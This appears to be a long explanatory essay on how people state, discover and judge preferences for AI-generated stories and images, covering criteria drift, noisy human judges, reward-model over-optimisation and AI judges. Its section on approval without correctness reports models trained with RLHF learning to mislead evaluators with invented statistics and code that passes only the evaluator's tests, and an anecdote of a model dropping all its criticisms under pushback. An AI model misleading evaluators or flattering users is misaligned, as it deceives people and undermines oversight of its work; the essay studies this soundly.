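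Asking questions may also help more than selecting them carefully. In a test on professional design tasks with simulated users, unaided prompts produced images that scored 0.471 for similarity to the intended image. Automatically rewriting the prompts raised the score to 0.513. When a language model asked questions with no set method for choosing them, the score reached 0.596. Choosing questions by calculating importance and uncertainty raised it only to 0.613, a gain well within the margin of error.

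Both systems start each task with no record of the user's preferences, but other tools carry preferences over from earlier tasks. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, lets users build a personal profile by choosing between pairs of pictures. The profile then influences the pictures it makes from their later prompts. The agent in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* uses models of different types of user, built from people's choices over several rounds, to decide which expanded prompts to offer next. A profile can save a regular user many clicks, but it is a guess based on earlier tasks. Someone who likes misty landscapes may still want a bright, flat icon for her hiking club.

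### Choosing, rating, pointing and editing

Besides choosing from a batch, the customer could rate a draft, point to what is wrong with it, or fix it herself. The table shows the most information each response could carry if she made no mistakes and every answer were equally likely.

| Response | Most it can carry | What she has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two drafts | 1 bit | Tell which is better |
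| Choose the best of nine | 3.2 bits | Keep nine drafts in mind |
| Mark each of nine as liked or not | 9 bits | Decide what counts as good enough |
| Rate one draft out of ten | 3.3 bits | Use the scale consistently |
| Point to the worst of 20 sentences | 4.3 bits | Locate the fault |
| Replace one of 150 words with one of 10,000 others | 20.5 bits | Know how to fix it |

Changing a single word can convey as much as twenty perfect comparisons, and systems can also learn a person's preferences from her edits over time. But editing demands more of her than any other response, and often she can't do it because she knows only that the paragraph is wrong. Pointing to a sentence is a good compromise because it shows where the problem is without requiring her to explain it.

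Ratings can give more information per second than comparisons if people can reliably tell enough levels apart. Bethi and colleagues' participants took about two and a half times as long to give a rating as to make a comparison. With ten distinguishable levels, a rating can carry more than three times as much information as a comparison. If people can distinguish only five, a rating carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison, so comparisons give slightly more information per second. Li and colleagues doubt that people can rate AI output consistently, so their system uses only clicks.

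Describing a preference is faster than choosing among outputs whenever a person has the right words. If only one draft in a thousand would be set in a lighthouse, the instruction "set it in a lighthouse" narrows the possibilities as much as ten perfect choices. The man who wanted Jörmungandr needed one word, and ten rounds of clicking could not replace it. Li and colleagues accept that written feedback is quicker when a problem is obvious or easy to describe. Their system relies on the user to name the essential objects at the start, because it is unlikely to find a missing one by trial and error.

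People often leave out things they could easily have said. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) had 76 people describe photographs so that an AI could recreate them. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time and typically wrote 74 words, but still omitted details that mattered. An assistant then asked them questions in words for as long as they were willing to answer.

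The researchers compared an ordinary small language model with a version they had trained to ask better questions. In training, they hid details from full descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Over 456 rounds with real people, the trained version needed 2.8 answers on average, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary model, and took 440 seconds rather than 534. Its questions also improved the match between the generated image and the photograph by nearly twice as much, although both improvements were small. However, each of its questions was about 21 words longer.

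Participants here could answer a question about the colour of a car just by looking. Someone who wants her story set in Britain but hasn't thought to mention it could answer a question about the setting just as easily. A question would not help her much with restraint, because she might say yes to "Should it be understated?" and still reject the next five drafts. Restraint is better judged by recognising it in a draft, and the results for APPO and Adaptive Prompt Elicitation suggest that recognition works at least for pictures.

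Recognizing what one likes takes longer with fiction than with pictures. A person can take in nine pictures at a glance, but reading nine 150-word paragraphs takes about five minutes per round. For text, Li and colleagues suggest showing fewer candidates at once. The customer could also start by choosing among opening sentences, though a sentence that works on its own may not lead to a good paragraph.

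She would do best to put the rented house, the solitary narrator and the ban on gore into the prompt, and to use her choices for everything she can't name. If she likes a draft only for its last line, she should point to that line instead of accepting the whole draft. Otherwise the next batch may repeat the creaking stair along with the line she liked, much like the trouble the APPO user had after clicking on every picture with one good feature.

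## How people's standards change as they judge

People change their standards as they judge, although selection loops usually treat a person's preference as a fixed target. Some criteria come to mind only when an output violates them. Even an articulate customer would have to read a ghost story in which the narrator explains the ghost's motives before she thought to ask for a narrator who never does.

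### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this effect criteria drift after watching nine people with experience building software on language models attempt a task that sounds easy to specify. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks on a model's answers. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, following a prompt that told it, among other things, not to extract hashtags. The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some answers good or bad, and looks for checks that agree with those marks.

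Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of bad answer they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided after reading more answers to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet mentioned #Nike, one didn't want Nike in the answer at all, while the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the # character, which suited only the second. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant who was reconsidering the same rule.

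Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what this particular model did. That may be right, but the study can't show it because the sessions were short and only three people reopened the tool to revise their criteria.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with other material, found much the same. The researchers asked 12 people who use AI evaluators at work to correct a model's scores for patients, essays, products or job applicants. Nine had trouble grasping the full range of cases and discovered their criteria gradually. One wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be exhaustive. Another, trying to type a correction, said "I don't know how to phrase this". The study led to a tool called Attune, which lets people drag a case to the score they think it deserves and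 uses that correction to constrain later scoring.

Both studies rely on what a few people said and did while working. They are good evidence that criteria drift happens among people who know their task well, but they don't measure how common it is.

### Making a move to see what it does

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, had described something similar among architects. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he follows a student, Petra, who is designing a school on an awkward slope. Her six classrooms seem too small in scale to do much with, so she joins them in pairs to make L shapes. She then sees that the new layout also puts neighbouring year groups together, which she says is closer to what she wanted educationally anyway.

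Schön called designing a conversation with the situation. The designer makes a move, looks at its consequences, including those she didn't intend, and reframes the problem in response. Judging is then part of working out what one wants. The ghost-story customer may have begun by wanting a frightening paragraph and now want one about a man who is bad at noticing things. She couldn't have put that in her first prompt, however carefully she wrote it, because she hadn't yet framed the task that way.

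People sometimes recognise a preference just by seeing a quality named. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool with controls for qualities that differ between drafts, on the grounds that a writer may not realise she wants a message to be less deferential until she sees that option.

### Turning a reaction into a rule

A reaction to one draft helps with later drafts if somebody can put it into words that pass a test. The customer could go about it like this:

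1. She rejects the fourth draft, in which a neighbour's child waves at an upstairs window, before trying to say why.
2. She compares it with the sixth, which she accepted. The fourth is a near miss, since both are quiet and free of gore, so there are fewer differences to consider than between the sixth and the storm.
3. She names a candidate reason. In the fourth draft the narrator notices that something is wrong. In the sixth he finds the kettle warm and goes on about the rent. Perhaps she wants a narrator who doesn't notice.
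4. She tests it on ten new pairs, as she could test whether the warm kettle mattered. Each pair is about a different odd detail, which the narrator notices in only one version.
5. She keeps the rule, changes it or drops it.

If the narrator's noticing made no difference to her, she would pick the oblivious one nine or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Nine out of ten is therefore good evidence for the rule. Suppose she rejects the oblivious narrator in the tenth pair because he finds a note in his own handwriting and carries on regardless, which makes him look stupid to her. She could narrow the rule to details that a preoccupied man might miss, but she would need new pairs to test it because she wrote the narrower rule to fit the old ones.

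She should also keep count of the reasons she tries. If she tests twenty irrelevant ones, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will pass. Because she knows which reason she is testing, she may choose the oblivious narrator just to be consistent. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked an answer as bad to be consistent with earlier marks. Mixing in pairs that test something else would make this harder.

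Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that runs much of this cycle. In the larger of their two studies, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour, using a simulated agent that picks apples among its neighbours' orchards. Each person judged varied examples and gave reasons. A language model then inferred which feature might matter, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it picked up rubbish. The person could accept or reject these features and judge the examples again. The system then asked about the cases where its predictions were least certain.

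People's definitions varied widely, and the system captured them significantly more accurately than the simpler methods Blair and colleagues compared it with. However, someone who had never thought about rubbish might start to include it in their definition because the system mentioned it.

*Taste Is Not a Moat*, a blog post, recommends a do-it-yourself method in which an AI offers paired options for 10 to 15 rounds and then writes a one-page summary of the user's taste. In its sample prompt, the AI critiques both options before the user chooses. Because the critique comes first, it may supply the reason that the user then reports as her own.

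### Rules inferred from edits

When someone edits a draft, she shows both what she disliked and what she would rather have. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, try to infer the preferences behind such edits, using a framework called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, and the system stores the description with a record of the document. For the next document, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

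Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two rival methods inferred one description to cover all kinds of document. With summaries, they led to more editing than no learning, which suggests that a rule can do harm outside the cases it came from.

The "user" in these trials was GPT-4, editing according to hidden instructions. For film reviews, the instruction was to use a direct, concise question-and-answer style. The trials therefore show that a system can partly recover a fixed preference that somebody has already put into words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not know all their preferences, and that preferences can change over time. Even in this easier case, the system's descriptions of the preferences were rough. For summaries, they were closest to the correct instruction only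 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. By the 199th document, the description for film reviews included "Whimsical Clarity", which was not part of the instruction.

Models also tend to use outdated preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests them on long simulated histories in which a user's preference changes. When the user only implied the change, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the current preference 27% of the time and the old one 38%. When the user stated it, the figures were 49% and 24.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better, choosing the current preference 58% of the time when the change was implied and 69% when it was stated. Both models did worse when the change was only implied, as it would be for a user who can't state how her standards have shifted.

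In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) start from a vague word instead of an edit. They call a quality such as originality a soft attribute, and define a description's softness as how varied its valid interpretations are. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed about which descriptions were softer, and clarifying a description changed their judgements consistently. Their system, AttriFy, estimates softness to decide whether to ask the user another question or write a small program that scores every text for the attribute. The user can inspect the scores and then accept, reject or revise the program.

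Such a system might define "understated" as few adjectives, short sentences or a narrator who doesn't react. Holter and colleagues present each program as one explicit version of what the user said, and don't claim it is the only correct one. They are right to be cautious, because a program can be explicit and still rank the customer's drafts in the wrong order.

### When the loop creates the preference

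The loop may help the customer find out what she already wanted, or it may create the preference it appears to uncover. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was stricter than they had meant, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Even Petra may have come to want neighbouring year groups together only when she saw them that way. Both readings are plausible because people form some preferences only as they answer.

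A finished-looking first draft can limit what people think to ask for. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-made screens for tasks such as planning an event, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, so they had plenty of preferences, or could at least produce them when asked. But they often said that the screens' polished look had kept them from considering changes, and one explained that "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it". This is weak evidence of anchoring, because people cannot reliably report what influences them and no comparison group saw rougher versions.

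Seeing something repeatedly can also make people like it more or less. The psychologist James Cutting found in 2003 that students came to prefer Impressionist paintings he had shown more often during a course. When Aaron Meskin and colleagues later repeated the experiment with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular artist whom critics despise, students liked the paintings less after seeing them more often. A customer who keeps seeing a model's recurring devices may therefore start to notice their weaknesses or grow to accept them.

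Experiments on writing with AI suggestions have proper comparison groups. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had slanted for or against social media. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that people wrote about it in their own words by 1.65.

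Some of this link may exist because an assistant responds to what the writer has already begun to say. But that doesn't explain as easily why people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 other writers and found that they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Slanted AI writing suggestions can shift people's opinions as well as their text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues that included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most had not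 noticed the slant.

There is evidence that AI also influences writing style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants in which AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing became more alike when they wrote with AI, even when they used models from different companies.

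These experiments show that AI can steer people who feel in control, so the customer's conviction that she has discovered what she really wanted is poor evidence that she has. But none of the experiments measured taste, and people may accept a suggestion to save effort yet still prefer their own sentence. The participants also saw suggestions as they wrote, whereas the customer reads whole drafts.

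### Telling discovery from drift

Practice is supposed to improve taste, so a change of standard isn't a fault in itself. The change becomes suspect if it depends on which outputs the person happened to see.

The customer could save twenty pairs of drafts from her first evening and judge them again a month later, without looking at her earlier choices. She will reverse a few by chance, but those reversals should go in both directions. Suppose her first choices split evenly between the model's usual style and something plainer, and seven of her eight reversals favour the usual style. Chance would produce seven or more in that direction only about 3.5% of the time, so her standard has probably moved towards the model's.

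Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, built a similar check into a study of 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated two batches of AI-generated research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Both batches included the same human-written idea, and none of the researchers knew in advance that it would be repeated. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the selection of AI ideas for the second batch. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of ten, but the unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44, so the higher scores alone don't show that the AI ideas had improved.

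The study's title claims more than its data show, because a rise of 0.44 could easily be chance. The data show more clearly that individuals were inconsistent, since their two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. People may therefore reverse a verdict because they apply a stable standard unevenly, so the direction of the customer's reversals matters more than their number.

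Repeating comparisons can show that her standards have changed, but not whether she has learned something or just got used to the generator. To find out, she could judge her accepted drafts against openings of similar length that people wrote without AI, with the labels removed. If she has learned to value an oblivious narrator, she should prefer one in the human openings too. If authors she used to enjoy now all seem flat beside the drafts, she has probably adapted to the generator. A developer with many users could test this more strictly by randomly assigning them different generators. The users' standards should differ between groups if they absorbed them from the generator, but be much the same if they discovered them.

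She could also ask herself again after a delay. Schön distinguished reflection during an activity from reflection after it, and Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used this distinction to study how people rate AI answers. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when a related email indicated that they might have acted on the advice. It collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs, falling in 32 of them. People revised their ratings after trying the advice, checking it elsewhere or thinking back over what they had asked.

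The fall in trust is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and tested several qualities, and most of the conversations were about homework. The repeated questions may also have affected the participants, since one said the questions had made her more wary of the chatbot's flattery. A story also has no outcome to check, so waiting can only help the reader forget the other drafts. The customer should reread the kettle paragraph without her list of rules, because with it she may only check that the paragraph follows them.

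## Where judgement by feel stops correcting

If the customer rereads the kettle paragraph a month later and no longer likes it, her standards may still be the same. People who judge by feel, even experts, often give the same thing different verdicts at different times.

### Judges who contradict themselves

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle, without knowing which ones they were. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The results prompted the fair's officials to consider changing how they ran the competition, according to the Los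 Angeles Times' *Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds* (2009).

The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If readers are similar, the customer's rejections are better evidence of her taste than how she ranks her favourites.

Hodgson (2009) also compared results across 13 American competitions. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those gold medallists won nothing in another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. Luck alone could produce figures like these. If every competition gave gold to a random 12% of its entries, 47% of the wines entered in five competitions would win at least one gold. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste between panels, but that can't explain why one judge gave three samples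 from the same bottle different scores.

Averaging is the standard remedy. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* judges then has an error of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging the judgements of four people halves the error if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four judgements reduces the error by only 31%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 45%, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share. *Improving Experts' Wine Quality Judgments* (Ashton, 2011) reanalysed a 1976 blind tasting of Californian and French wines in Paris and found that averaging the ratings of as few as two judges would have improved on their individual judgements.

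Votes work the same way. If a person chooses the better of two drafts 75% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others, the majority of three choices is right 84% of the time, the majority of five 90% and the majority of nine 95%. Adding friends' votes would reduce the noise faster, but it would also average away whatever is peculiar to the customer's taste. She should therefore use only her own votes, judging her last few drafts on several different days and in a different order each time.

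### Pushing a score too far

A reward model trained on thousands of choices averages out much of the noise in them, but it still makes mistakes. If a generator writes enough candidates, some will score highly because of those mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then generated *n* answers to each prompt and selected the one that a small reward model scored highest.

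The larger *n* is, the less the chosen answers resemble what the generator usually writes. The researchers measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for picking the best of *n* is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality over an answer picked at random is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

*α* is how steeply quality rises at first, and *β* is how strongly the small model's mistakes then lower it. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates.

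| Candidates | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the first ten candidates provide nearly three quarters of the greatest possible gain, and 60,000 candidates give a slightly worse result than 100. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looks only at that score will not see the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

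Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any that the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores, even when they are far longer than anyone would want. Random error in the scores cannot fully explain the decline. Suppose a score is true quality plus an error that varies just as much. On average, half of a top-scoring draft's lead is then real and half is luck, so the reader still gains, though less than the score suggests.

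The decline also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train a generator directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), also fits this kind of training, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

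Gao and colleagues found that collecting more comparisons helps, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, KL).

Choosing more selectively stops helping once the divergence reaches about ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. When a system picks the best of *n* candidates, the number worth generating therefore grows roughly in proportion to *M*. The gain grows with √ln *M*, which increased by only 40% when the researchers raised *M* from 600 to 300,000.

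In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak in quality followed this rule closely, and only slightly less closely when they added enough noise to make about a third of the choices wrong. A developer with inconsistent judges can therefore still make progress by collecting more choices. But these experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and the noise was independent from one choice to the next, whereas people often share their mistakes.

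Fresh human judgements address the main cause of the decline, because they train the reward model on the kind of output it must score next. Gao and colleagues calculated that in reinforcement learning, splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add *β* × *d* × ln *k* to the gain. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, one round of distance 6 yields a gain of 0.6, while four rounds of 1.5 yield 4.8 in total.

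That is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that every round works as well as the first, which cannot hold indefinitely. By the same calculation, fresh judgements don't recover what a developer loses to random error in the scores.

Over-optimisation is less of a risk for the customer who picks her own drafts, because she has no reward model for a generator to exploit and will never read 1,400 ghost stories to find one she likes. However, human judges also have weaknesses that can make a draft seem better than it is.

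### Approval without correctness

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the large reward model's verdict was correct by definition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks where people's verdicts can be wrong. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a generator on people's choices.) In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

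The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for being right. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
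|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of chatbot users' choices | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, scored by a model of judgements on this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and internally consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. One program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. Yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first one.

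Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain this. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its outputs were correct, it misled people far less often, which suggests the problem comes from rewarding what looks correct. The models were small ones from 2023, though, and in the programming task the two simple tests only imitated how people check code. The size of the effect may be quite different in current systems.

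Averaging does not help here. If each evaluator has a 70% chance of approving a wrong answer, and the evaluators judge independently, a majority of nine will approve it 90% of the time. Giving evaluators more time would probably help. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Flattery can win approval too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. An assistant has far more opportunity to flatter a reader when it discusses her own writing than when it writes her a ghost story. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes an exchange in which its writer sent an essay to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when the writer argued back. The model had either invented the flaws or abandoned sound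 criticism, so its final agreement was no evidence that the essay was good.

This is only one exchange, but it suggests that a writer who wants an AI's opinion should give it two drafts without revealing which one is hers or which she prefers. A draft can also win approval because it is striking at first, which is another reason to follow Hume's advice and reread it before accepting it.

### What a reader can tell by reading

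Feel is the right way to judge some qualities. If the rhythm of a sentence pleases the customer, no outside test could show that it doesn't. She may feel differently tomorrow, and a better reader may hear something she missed, but both judgements still depend on someone reading the sentence and responding to it.

Other faults are on the page, but a reader can miss them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes an AI-written story in which a map shows a river. In the next line, the river has not existed for centuries, and the question is how it can be missing from the map. Someone enjoying the prose could easily miss this, but a second reading only for contradictions would probably catch it.

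Many faults do not show on the page. A reader cannot feel whether a story has copied its best line from another author, whether the kind of kettle it describes existed in the year the story is set, or whether a well-designed web page exposes its users' passwords. Checking for these faults requires a search, a reference book and a security test. Effects that build up over months, such as growing tired of a style or coming to rely on an assistant's opinion, also do not show in a one-minute comparison. A developer can detect them only by following the same people over time.

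People should therefore check for hidden faults first, then choose by feel among the drafts that pass. If they choose first, they may be too lenient when checking a draft they already love. The checks also have to be thorough, because a generator trained against a few simple tests can learn to pass only those.

### AI judges in place of people

People cannot supply all the judgements that training requires. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates eight outputs for one prompt and compares every pair on each criterion in a rubric. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons. At the pace of the people who compared paintings for Bethi and colleagues, one prompt would take more than an hour, and stories take longer to judge than paintings. The training involves many prompts and continues for more than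 a thousand steps, so developers use AI judges.

An AI judge may share the generator's faults. Training makes a model's writing more uniform and predictable. If it also makes the model rate predictable writing higher, an AI judge will reward the kind of writing the customer is tired of.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Each copy wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. As writers, the models did become more predictable. A model from the other family found the trained copies' stories 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

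Training hardly changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges. When the researchers asked which of two stories was better, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because the study used only ten story prompts, so an increase of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

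The researchers also checked whether the judges could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the real story.

| Judge | Asked which was "more creative" | Asked which was "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before this training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after all training | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr before this training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after learning from example answers | 13% | 88% |
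| Zephyr after all training | 40% | 98% |

One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it was picking the more unusual text, whether or not that text made sense. The fully trained OLMo-2 judge mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. A developer who asks an AI judge which text is more creative could get confident answers unrelated to creativity.

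When asked about creativity, the trained judges were influenced more by the order of the stories than the untrained ones were, and they favoured longer stories more strongly. No judge reliably noticed when the second story in a pair answered a different prompt, even when asked which story was better, so a judge could choose an excellent story that ignored the prompt.

Developers can correct for some of this by showing each pair in both orders, adjusting for length, and including a few scrambled texts to check whether the judge can tell them from intact ones. The study covers only two old families of small models, and larger judges may do better on all of these checks. It also couldn't fully separate a preference for unpredictable stories from one for stories by later copies of the model.

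The researchers tried to settle that by producing stories that differed only in predictability. The less predictable ones often made no sense. The two researchers compared eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. So an AI judge that prefers predictable writing may sometimes be right.

### Testing whether a judge has taste

Before developers trust an AI judge, they need to compare its choices with those of good human judges. Wu and colleagues built the TasteBench benchmark for this purpose. Three experts chose the better item in each of 250 pairs, which covered visual work, branding, books and technical design. The five AI models tested agreed with the experts on 94.8% to 97.2% of the pairs.

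A high score did not require judgement. The researchers had usually put the better item first, so always choosing the first item scored 95.6%, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Choosing only by telltale words in the file names scored 91.2%.

Wu and colleagues shuffled the order of the items before testing the models, so the models did not gain from it. But the pairs were too easy. In every pair of books, brands and technical designs, all five models made the same choice as the experts, who were unanimous. The models differed only on visual work, where they scored between 84% and 91%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has not measured any subject in which every model gets full marks.

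They released a tool for randomising the order, and recommend reporting the scores of such simple rules beside those of the models. Making the pairs harder is more difficult, because the benchmark excludes any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. The researchers acknowledge that this may discard the most interesting disagreements about taste. But the customer needs help with close calls, since she can reject the storm and the creaking stair by herself.

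### Training a writer against a changing rubric

Motwani and colleagues trained writing models against rubrics, which Spangher and colleagues left to later work, and also found over-optimisation. When they trained a model on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality, as judged by another AI model, rose for about 100 training steps and then fell.

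Their remedy is to change the target before the decline sets in:

1. A small model called Qwen3-4B writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A copy of the original model, which the training never updates, compares the stories in pairs on a single criterion. Each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. After 100 steps, the researchers add a second criterion, and after another 100 a third.
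4. The newest criterion always counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half.

On a fiction benchmark with an AI judge, stories from a model trained this way beat the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons. Stories from a model trained on the whole rubric at once with absolute scores beat the original's in 57.5%. The new method also preserved more variety in the model's output. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and original models, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time.

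The changing rubric accounts for only part of the improvement. A fixed rubric used with pairwise comparisons won 69.6% on the same benchmark, so most of the improvement there came from comparing the stories in pairs. On another writing benchmark, the fixed rubric with comparisons scored slightly higher than the full method. The annotators compared the new model only with the original, so their choices cannot show whether people prefer the results of a changing rubric to those of a fixed one.

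Still, the researchers collected no human choices for the training, and people preferred the result. The method relies on a model, like a person, often being able to recognise a better story than it usually writes. It therefore depends on what the original model, acting as judge, already recognises and on what the researchers put in the rubric. If the judge can't tell that a sentence is lifeless, and no criterion in the rubric helps it do so, the comparisons will not teach the writing model to avoid such sentences.

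### Whether AI can acquire taste

The Algorithmic Bridge's essay argues that AI will never have good taste. On its account, taste is mostly rejection, and people who have it find the great majority of things intolerable. Leo Tolstoy found *Hamlet* repulsive and tedious, and Virginia Woolf despised James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which Vladimir Nabokov thought a masterpiece. Such people disagree about what is good, but they wouldn't change their verdicts to please others. AI companies need assistants that suit everyone, so their models give way under pressure, as Fable 5.2 did over the five flaws.

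This argument is about what companies will sell rather than what AI can do, and its author concedes that AI is not inherently incapable of discernment. One reader commented that the essay in effect explains how to give AI taste, by letting a model be opinionated.

A reward model already meets the essay's demand for firmness, because it gives a story the same score however long the writer argues with it. Companies that need an agreeable assistant can still train a separate judging model that nobody chats with. But firmness is not enough for good taste, since someone can firmly reject every poem except his own. The essay's examples are persuasive largely because we already admire Tolstoy and Woolf for other reasons.

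The case for AI taste rests on results. People preferred stories by a model that had learned from its own comparisons, and expert readers preferred passages by a model fine-tuned on a single author's books. If taste is the ability to tell better from worse, a judge that did so reliably in new and difficult cases would have taste, even if it felt nothing. Kant would disagree, because he thought a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure, but reliability matters more to someone choosing a judge of ghost stories.

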